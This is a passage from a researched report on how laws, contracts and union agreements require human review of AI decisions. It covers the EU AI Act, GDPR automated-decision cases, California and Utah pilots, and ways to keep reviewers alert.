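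### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for recruitment and credit scoring, according to the law firm Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since even the trained physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice.

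Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't normally require a person to approve individual decisions. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. But Article 26 doesn't limit how many decisions each overseer handles or set a share of errors they must catch, and it leaves deployers free to organize their own staff. A firm with two overseers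 could claim to comply whether it makes 200 decisions a day or 20,000.

None of these duties applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were running late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

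Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it could avoid the oversight rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The same amendments weakened a general duty to train staff. Firms previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they only have to take measures to support it. Article 26 still has a stricter requirement that overseers be trained.

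### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented.

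A firm that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision about someone must let that person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must also include suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" lets firms add a person to the process and argue that Article 22 no longer applies. EU data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

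#### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the EU (2023) considered a related way to avoid the human review requirement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA disclosed her score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

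The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's final refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not learn how the score worked, because SCHUFA would not have to explain it and the bank generally couldn't.

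The ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so a firm can break it even if nobody objects. The ruling doesn't settle how carefully a bank employee must review an application, or how heavily a lender can rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. A lender that grants loans to many applicants with poor scores can argue more convincingly that its staff really decide.

#### Symbolic review at Uber

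In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on what Uber's human reviewers had done when the company accused drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 case summary, the drivers received a notice without any personal contact. When they asked for information about the decisions, Uber replied that its staff had reviewed them.

A lower court had accepted Uber's argument, but the appeal court found that the human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, which entitled the drivers to an explanation. The quotation comes from Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a lawyer who assisted the drivers.

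Three of the four drivers in the deactivation case succeeded, according to the law firm BDK Advokati. In a linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, drivers asked about a fraud probability score, an earnings profile and how Ola allocated journeys. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted the requests for information across the three Uber and Ola cases.

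These cases were about access to information, and the court did not order Uber to hire more reviewers or spend longer on each case. But in October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to provide the information as ordered, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). A firm that would rather not pay for careful review may still find such cases expensive, particularly since a single case can expose how it handles thousands of others.

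#### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). The Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop that change in early 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The contract exception could still become broader. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) would let a firm automate a decision under this exception even if a human could also make it. That matters for loans, because a bank can always have an employee decide. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October, but that talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own. The existing Article 22 applies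 until the two institutions adopt a change.

The Commission's wider proposal could also make token review harder to expose. Turki (2026) reports in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers used those rights to obtain the evidence for their case.

### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, allow most significant automated decisions without a contract, a specific law or the person's consent. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

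In the UK, a firm that automates a significant decision must tell the person affected, let them respond, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. The UK has kept the right to a human review but removed most of the limits on when firms can automate these decisions.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful. They could use that power to rule out token approvals, or to lower the standard without a new Act.

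### California's two approaches

#### Doctors and insurance denials

California's SB 1120 has applied to health plans and insurers since January 2025. It prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

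The law requires an approval gate with a qualified reviewer and lists what the reviewer must consider. A doctor who approves denials in batches without opening the files would not meet this requirement. The law also covers ordinary software, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its system is too simple to be AI.

California already reserved medical-necessity denials for doctors and other qualified professionals before SB 1120. The law adds limits on the software and lets regulators inspect it, but if doctors were signing denials without reading them, the main problem was enforcement. SB 1120 also has a large gap, because federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves.

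#### Human involvement under the privacy rules

From January 1, 2027, California's privacy regulations give people rights over automated decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means the business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement".

To count as involved, a person must meet three conditions:

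- They know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
- They review and analyze the output, along with any other relevant information.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This definition is more precise than the GDPR's "solely", and regulators can check each condition separately. For example, they can ask whether the reviewer opened the application file, how often the reviewer overruled the system, and whether a manager could punish the reviewer for doing so.

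A business that uses the technology without human involvement must tell people beforehand, explain its decisions on request, and generally let people opt out. It can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. A business that involves a human has none of these duties, so it can avoid them through careful review or, if nobody checks, by convincingly pretending to review. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helped a human decide, which would have made pretending less useful.

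### Colorado and the federal challenge

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It would have let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature first delayed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. People can still ask for human review of an adverse decision, but firms have to provide it only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. A firm that makes thousands of small decisions may argue that reviewing them isn't commercially reasonable.

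The federal government has tried to stop states from making rules like these. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that criticized Colorado's original law by name. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. In April 2026, the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the original Colorado law.

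An executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes Congress or a court ruling, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Still, the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a state from passing or enforcing a strict law.

The table compares the main rules, including the maximum fines.

| Rule | Who reviews, and when | Reviewer's authority | How a firm shows compliance | Penalty |
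|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Trained overseers, while the system is in use | Override or stop the system | Technical documents, instructions and logs | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR Article 22 | A competent person, during the decision or on request afterwards | Change the decision | Impact assessments, records, answers to access requests | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
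| UK data protection law | A person at the firm, on request after the decision | Reconsider the decision | Notices, impact assessments and records | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other qualified professional, before any denial | Makes the decision | Written policies; regulators can inspect the software | Regulators' penalties; a willful violation by a health plan is a crime |
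| California privacy rules | A person involved in each decision, or on appeal | Make or change the decision | Risk assessments and notices | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A person, on request after an adverse decision | Reconsider the decision | Notices and records | Up to $20,000 per violation |

For large companies, the maximum fine in the EU and UK is the higher of the two amounts. The AI Act caps fines for small and mid-sized firms at the lower amount.

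### A loan refusal confirmed in ten seconds

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a personal loan. A clerk sees the applicant's score and the recommendation, but not the application, and clicks "confirm" after ten seconds. The clerk has confirmed 498 of the last 500 recommended refusals.

Under the GDPR, refusing a loan is a significant decision, so the main question is whether the clerk's involvement is real. The strongest evidence against the bank is that the clerk never saw the application and so couldn't have considered all the relevant data. A court following the reasoning in the Uber case would probably treat the review as symbolic. The ten-second review time and the 498 confirmations are weaker evidence, because a clerk might need only a moment to see that an applicant is 16, and the software could be right that often. If the score came from an outside agency and largely determined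 the result, the score would itself be an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling.

The refusal could still be lawful if the bank offers a real human review on request and either relies on the applicant's explicit consent or argues that automation was necessary for entering into the contract. The necessity argument is uncertain because the 2018 guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly. If no exception applies, the bank has broken the law even if the refusal was correct.

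The clerk would fail California's test too, because even a clerk who understands the score and has the authority to overrule it hasn't reviewed any other relevant information. But California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which generally includes data from personal loan applications. The bank would therefore probably have no obligations to this applicant under the state's rules on automated decisions. The rules are more likely to apply to a loan to a sole trader's business, which the federal law doesn't cover.

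Another federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the bank to give the reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them, but it doesn't require a human reviewer.

The clerk's work takes little time, which helps explain why a bank might keep it. At ten seconds each, 10,000 refusals a year take about 28 hours. A careful 20-minute review of every refusal would take more than 3,300 hours. If the bank admitted that the decisions were automated and 5% of refused applicants asked for a 20-minute review, the reviews would take about 167 hours.

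Reviewing refusals on request would probably correct more errors than the clerk does, at a twentieth of the cost of reviewing everything. However, no one would check the refusals of applicants who don't know their rights or who go to another bank instead of asking for a review.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that laws requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some emphasized that staff could overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human input.

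Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Research shows that they often defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy. The low catch rates in tests of reviewers support this objection.

His second objection is that oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm can reassure the public by promising that a person will always make the final decision, and it never has to show that the algorithm is good enough to use. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software supplier can blame the clerk who clicked "confirm", although the clerk had little chance of noticing the error.

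Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the proposal, and the agency couldn't go ahead without democratic approval.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports part of his argument. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. A bank that relied on reviewers like these to prevent discrimination would have a checkpoint in name only, even if the reviewers were trained and had the authority to overrule the system.

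Some legal scholars accept much of Green's evidence but think lawmakers can design better oversight. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), argues that the law should treat overseers as fallible and build in checks on them, such as limited terms, collective decisions and outside scrutiny. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that a person can have purposes other than catching errors, such as hearing an applicant's side or taking responsibility. They want lawmakers to specify which job the person has and provide what the person needs to do it.

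A reviewer who hears an applicant's side can be valuable even if they catch few of the errors. But that doesn't justify a law that relies on the reviewer to prevent errors, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which aims to minimize risks to health, safety and rights.

The Uber case is a better answer to Green's second objection. Uber argued that it didn't have to explain its decisions because humans had reviewed them, and the court rejected that argument after looking at what the reviewers had done. If courts ask for that evidence, human review can't legitimize a bad system so easily. However, the drivers had to sue to get that far, and most people who lose a loan or a job won't. Green's proposal would protect more people because organizations would have to produce the evidence before anyone was harmed. But it would delay good systems as well as bad ones, and private firms have no obvious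 equivalent of the democratic approval it calls for.

### Effects on staffing, review time and denials

No published study appears to show that any of these laws changed how many reviewers firms employ, how long reviewers spend on each case or how often firms refuse people. The requirements of the EU AI Act, the new Colorado law and California's rules on automated decisions don't apply yet, so such evidence can't exist for them. The UK's new rules are less than a year old.

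The GDPR has applied since 2018, but nobody seems to have compared review times before and after. The court cases show that some firms had weak review and that judges can penalize a firm for withholding information, but not whether other firms improved their review in response. A bank could have hired better reviewers, changed its paperwork, or accepted that its decisions were automated and offered appeals.

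Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but only if the tools replace or substantially assist human discretion. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. An employer that claims its staff make the real decisions can therefore avoid publishing an audit. California's privacy rules have a similar exemption for human involvement but define it much more strictly.

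SB 1120 offers the best chance of a proper test, because a researcher could compare denial rates before and after January 2025 in the health plans it covers with those in employers' self-funded plans, which it doesn't cover. The study would also need the time doctors spent on each file and the share of denials that independent reviewers later overturned, since an insurer could deny fewer claims because its software improved. California already publishes the results of independent medical reviews, but insurers hold the records of their doctors' review times.

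## Contracts, insurance and union agreements that require human review

A contract can specify details that statutes leave open, such as how many cases a person must check before a firm may check fewer. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, is a rare public example. It sets out in advance how physicians' review of those renewals will shrink.

### Utah's timetable for reducing review

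Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to pay Doctronic $4 to renew one of about 190 medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The patient proves their identity, photographs the old label and answers an AI's questions about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. If the AI finds a renewal appropriate, the prescription goes to a pharmacy. The AI can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

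Utah normally lets only licensed professionals make this decision. Under the agreement, signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce that rule against Doctronic for 12 months, as long as the company kept to the terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

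| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The agreement sets a single total of 250 patients for phase one and doesn't divide it by drug, so the AI could reach phase two before a physician had checked any renewals of some drugs. Some reports, including Nonalgorithmic's, instead describe phase one as the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. The agreement lists at least nine classes of medicines, so a limit for each class would require at least 2,250 reviews in advance.

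The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in phase one before phase two can begin, so reaching 250 patients isn't supposed to be enough. But the agreement names measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, without setting a minimum score for any of them. It also doesn't restart the count if the company changes the AI. The state therefore has to judge each step as it comes, probably under pressure from the company to move on.

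The timetable can also change quietly, because the director of the state's AI office can approve amendments in writing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

### What the first reviews found

In May, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious.

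Doctronic has publicized a higher agreement rate of 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and the 97% counts every renewal that either of them accepted. This is a generous test, since only the objections got a second opinion. Even so, the second physician shared about a third of the first one's doubts. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended roughly two renewals that neither physician was ready to accept.

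Nonalgorithmic cites later data on 2,317 requests from January through September, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. That is far below 72%, probably because the two figures count different things. The 2,317 requests may include some from people who gave up or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 of the reviewed renewals.

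All these reviews share a weakness, because the physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something important, the reviewer might never know. Some medicines on the list are safe only with regular blood tests, but researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that the system can see lab results or physicians' notes. The state has since begun an independent review by ten volunteer clinicians.

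About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. Caution or low demand may explain this. Many patients renew more than one medicine, so fewer than 600 completed renewals may not have involved many more than 250 patients.

### A licensing board without a veto

The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live. In an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called for the program's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that each refill needs a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who skip this step may stay on outdated treatment for years.

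The state refused a day later. It pointed out that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. That answer covers only phase one, but the board was mostly worried about what would follow. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the five-member panel overseeing the program had no doctors on it, although the state says several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch.

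The criticism had some effect. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides prepared for the board, lists changes including outside validation of the company's data, stricter rules on health records and the removal of one drug. The office and the board also formed a joint working group.

The model is spreading. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a second agreement, with Legion Health for some psychiatric medicines. Its first phase is also set at 250, but counted in requests. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. In its slides, the state asks the board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

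### Conditions set by suppliers

Many more firms have agreed to human review by accepting an AI supplier's usage policy rather than by negotiating it. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified professional to review advice or decisions in areas such as law, healthcare, insurance and employment before they reach the person affected. Since September 2025, this requirement has applied only to consumer-facing uses. OpenAI's policy, updated in October 2025, prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Google's policy has a similar rule for decisions that could seriously harm people's rights.

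These policies cover a great many firms, but they are hard to enforce. A supplier can see the text that passes through its model but usually not whether somebody read the answer before a patient or job applicant received it. Anthropic's study of API traffic had the same limitation. No supplier appears to have publicly cut off a customer for skipping the required review.

A hardware supplier can have much more influence. In early May 2025, the self-driving truck company Aurora announced that it was hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. About two weeks later, PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in that seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora complied, although its chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote that the company's testing showed a person wasn't needed there for safety.

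PACCAR got an observer in the cab, but the observer did not drive. The software remained responsible for everything, including pulling over in an emergency. But Aurora later announced plans to run trucks from another manufacturer, International, without an observer.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and officials pressed Anthropic to drop both limits.

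Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26, arguing that current AI wasn't reliable enough for such weapons. Officials said they had no plans to use the models for either purpose, but that a supplier shouldn't decide what the military may lawfully do. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued. The first rulings were split. In March, a federal judge in California blocked the measures, and in April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

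OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. OpenAI says the contract prohibits using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so it could weaken a clause like this by changing the policy, but OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing. OpenAI also runs the models on its own cloud systems and keeps security-cleared staff involved, so it has a better chance of noticing a breach than a supplier that hands over its software.

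The dispute shows that a clause gives a supplier little protection when the customer can retaliate outside the contract. In an ordinary commercial dispute, Anthropic would at worst have lost $200 million in revenue.

### Posts and decisions that unions reserve for people

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have one of the strongest agreements. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, closed the ports for three days in October 2024, and automation was the last major issue settled. The resulting contract, which runs until September 2030, prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. It also requires additional union jobs for some new semi-automated cranes.

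This clause protects jobs, and it protects the quality of checking only indirectly. A worker who supervises several cranes from a control room may satisfy the clause without watching any of them closely. But a breach would be easy to notice, because union members work at the terminals and would see a crane running without an operator.

The contract negotiated by Politico's journalists requires the company to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would materially affect their jobs, and to provide human oversight when AI assists with newsgathering. The union filed a grievance over AI-written live summaries of events in the 2024 presidential campaign and over a tool that generated reports for subscribers. In November 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had violated both requirements.

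The case is important because someone outside the company checked whether the promised human oversight had happened. Politico's journalists could spot the errors without secret records because the summaries appeared on the company's website. But the ruling came more than a year after the first summaries, so the clause did not work as an approval gate on the product.

### Insurers' exclusions and Doctronic's malpractice cover

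Some insurers have responded to AI by refusing to cover it. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard wording to general business policies that excludes injuries and damage arising from generative AI. The wording comes from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes.

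A blanket exclusion makes errors more expensive for the firm, which is a reason to keep a checkpoint that works. But it doesn't reward careful review itself, because the firm is uninsured whether or not a person checked the output. To encourage review, an insurer would have to make it a condition of cover or lower premiums for firms that do it, and then verify that it took place.

Doctronic has taken the opposite route. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that the company says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. The agreement with Utah doesn't require such a policy, and Doctronic doesn't appear to have published its terms. It is unclear whether the premium rises in phase two, when physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance. If it does, the insurer has an interest in the timetable; otherwise, the move adds nothing to Doctronic's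 insurance costs.

### Code review in security audits

Companies that handle card payments must follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card networks impose through contracts. It requires a review of custom software before release. If the review is manual, the reviewer must be someone other than the code's author and know how to find security flaws, and management must approve the result. But the standard permits automated reviews, so a company can meet this requirement without anyone reading the code.

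The rule about authors has also become ambiguous because, as in the studies of public repositories, the result depends on whether a coding agent counts as the author or as a tool. An auditor who counts the agent as the author could accept the developer who requested a change as the independent reviewer.

SOC 2, the audit that Manji's startup was preparing for, gives firms even more freedom. A company describes its own controls for approving changes, and the auditor tests whether it followed them. If the company no longer wants human approval, it can describe a different control next year, as long as its auditor and customers accept it. An auditor who looked only at GitHub's records would have missed that agents had submitted some of the startup's approvals.

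### What makes a clause hold

The agreements differ most in who can detect a breach and in what happens once they lapse.

| Agreement | Who could detect a breach | Main cost of a breach | If the agreement lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah and Doctronic | State officials, from monthly reports and logs | Loss of protection from licensing enforcement | A licensed person must approve renewals again |
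| Suppliers' usage policies | The supplier, but only from what passes through its model | Loss of access to the model | The requirement disappears |
| PACCAR's request to Aurora | Anyone who can see into the cab | A damaged relationship with a truck maker | Aurora could remove the observer |
| Union contracts | Union members at work | Arbitration | Most terms continue during bargaining |
| PCI DSS | An assessor, usually once a year | Higher fees or loss of card payments | The company can no longer take cards |

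It is much easier to verify that a person was present than that they paid attention. Anyone can see an empty driver's seat, but in most records a careless approval looks the same as a careful one. Parties that want an enforceable clause will therefore tend to require staffed posts and signatures, which a firm can provide without meaningful review. A better clause would also require records of what the reviewer opened, how long the review took and how often the reviewer overruled the AI.

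A right to audit is of little use if the company being audited controls the evidence. Doctronic has to log every decision and report its agreement rates monthly, but its own physicians produce those rates. The agreement also exempts its AI from the usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, so a person harmed by a bad renewal may find it hard to reconstruct what happened. Utah's files fall under the state's public records law, but outsiders have no such right to see a private contract between a hospital and a software company.

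Penalties can be too severe to use. Utah can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but officials are unlikely to close a program they have promoted over one late monthly report. A supplier would be similarly reluctant to cut off a large customer. Utah also has the milder options of changing the pilot's terms or demanding a plan to fix a problem. Sending Doctronic back to phase one would be a credible response to a poor month, because it would cost the company money without shutting down the service.

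Bargaining power often matters more than the wording. Aurora agreed to PACCAR's request because it needed PACCAR's trucks. The licensing board had a strong medical argument but no power to stop the pilot, so it could win only changes to the terms. The dockworkers had leverage because they could close ports. A hospital that dislikes a supplier's human review rule can look for another supplier, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can monitor its use.

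Bargaining power also shifts over time, and a clause may last only until the next negotiation, when the party that benefits if talks fail has the advantage. If Utah's agreement with Doctronic expires, the company has to go back to having licensed people approve renewals, so only the company needs a new deal. The original 12-month term ended in October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running at the start of December, which suggests that the state granted the extension. When any extension ends, Doctronic will need a change in the law or a new arrangement.

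By contrast, a supplier can rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes, and competition gives it a reason to loosen the terms. Anthropic needed no other party's consent to limit its review requirement to consumer-facing uses.

### How liability changes the incentive

Doctronic charges $4 a renewal, which doesn't pay for much physician review. Assuming a physician costs $150 an hour, the whole fee covers 96 seconds. A two-minute review would cost $5, so the company would lose money on every renewal in phase one, even with no other expenses.

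Under the break-even rule, whether the company should keep paying for review depends partly on who bears the harm. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 would cause harm averaging $20,000, and physicians catch half of these cases. Review then prevents $10 of harm per renewal on average. If the company had to pay for all the harm, the $5 review would be worth its cost. If it expected to pay for only 30%, review would save it $3 per renewal, and it would save money by stopping.

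Doctronic's terms of service could lower its share in this way. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted in March that the terms disclaimed liability for the system. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers found that the terms deny any physician-patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. The agreement with Utah preserves patients' legal remedies, but these are worth less if the patient has to arbitrate alone for a capped sum. The state's slides list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements but don't show what changed.

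Insurance can weaken the incentive further. A company with full cover and a fixed premium saves almost nothing by preventing a claim, at least until the policy is renewed. If the insurer charged $6 more per renewal when there was no advance review, the $5 review would pay for itself again.

The type of liability matters as well as the amount. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A physician's signature may help show that the firm took such care, so the firm has a reason to keep the signature even if the physician catches no errors. Under strict liability, the firm pays for harm regardless of its precautions, so a checkpoint is valuable only if it stops errors. Strict liability is therefore less likely to produce nominal checkpoints, although it may also discourage firms from offering useful services at low prices.

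Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah bill, published on November 24, that would treat whoever controls an autonomous system as a healthcare provider if the system acts before a clinician's review. A patient could sue the controller for malpractice and, if there were several controllers, recover the full amount from any one of them. The patient would presumably still have to prove substandard care, so this isn't strict liability, but a developer could no longer argue that only clinicians can commit malpractice.

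The draft's definition of meaningful review excludes checking only a sample, checking after the output has reached the patient, and review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time. By that standard, only phase one of Doctronic's timetable includes meaningful review of every renewal. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, and no such agreement could waive malpractice liability.

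Liability that falls on the reviewer rather than the firm can make the human check less independent. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, 72.9% did. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to follow the AI's warnings even when they seem wrong. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms reduced the share siding with the patient to 48.8%.

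In a second experiment, about 75% of jurors sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, but 53% sided against one who had also read it beforehand. If jurors reason this way, paying for an independent first reading would help hospitals in court. But that reading takes extra time, and a hospital has little reason to pay for it if the radiologist alone bears the blame.

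## Ways to design human review so that it lasts

Much of the field evidence on how to keep human review working comes from airport baggage screening, where screeners have long had to stay alert for threats that almost never appear. Reviewers of mostly correct AI output face the same difficulty. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, including enforced breaks and planted errors, though they haven't tested the combination.

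### Fake threats in airport baggage

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags on the screener's monitor. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added picture. EU rules require screeners who catch too few fakes to retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

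The fakes measure each screener's catch rate. They also make threats less rare, and people miss more of the things they seldom see. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched displays for a T or an O, each present in 10% of ordinary trials. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a target, the same letter four times out of five. The catch rate for that letter in the ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and false alarms stayed rare. The catch rate for the other letter rose three points, which could be chance. In another version, the catch rate did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the extra trials.

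If a company plants only security flaws in the code its reviewers check, the reviewers may get better at finding security flaws but no better at finding other errors, such as a wrong tax calculation.

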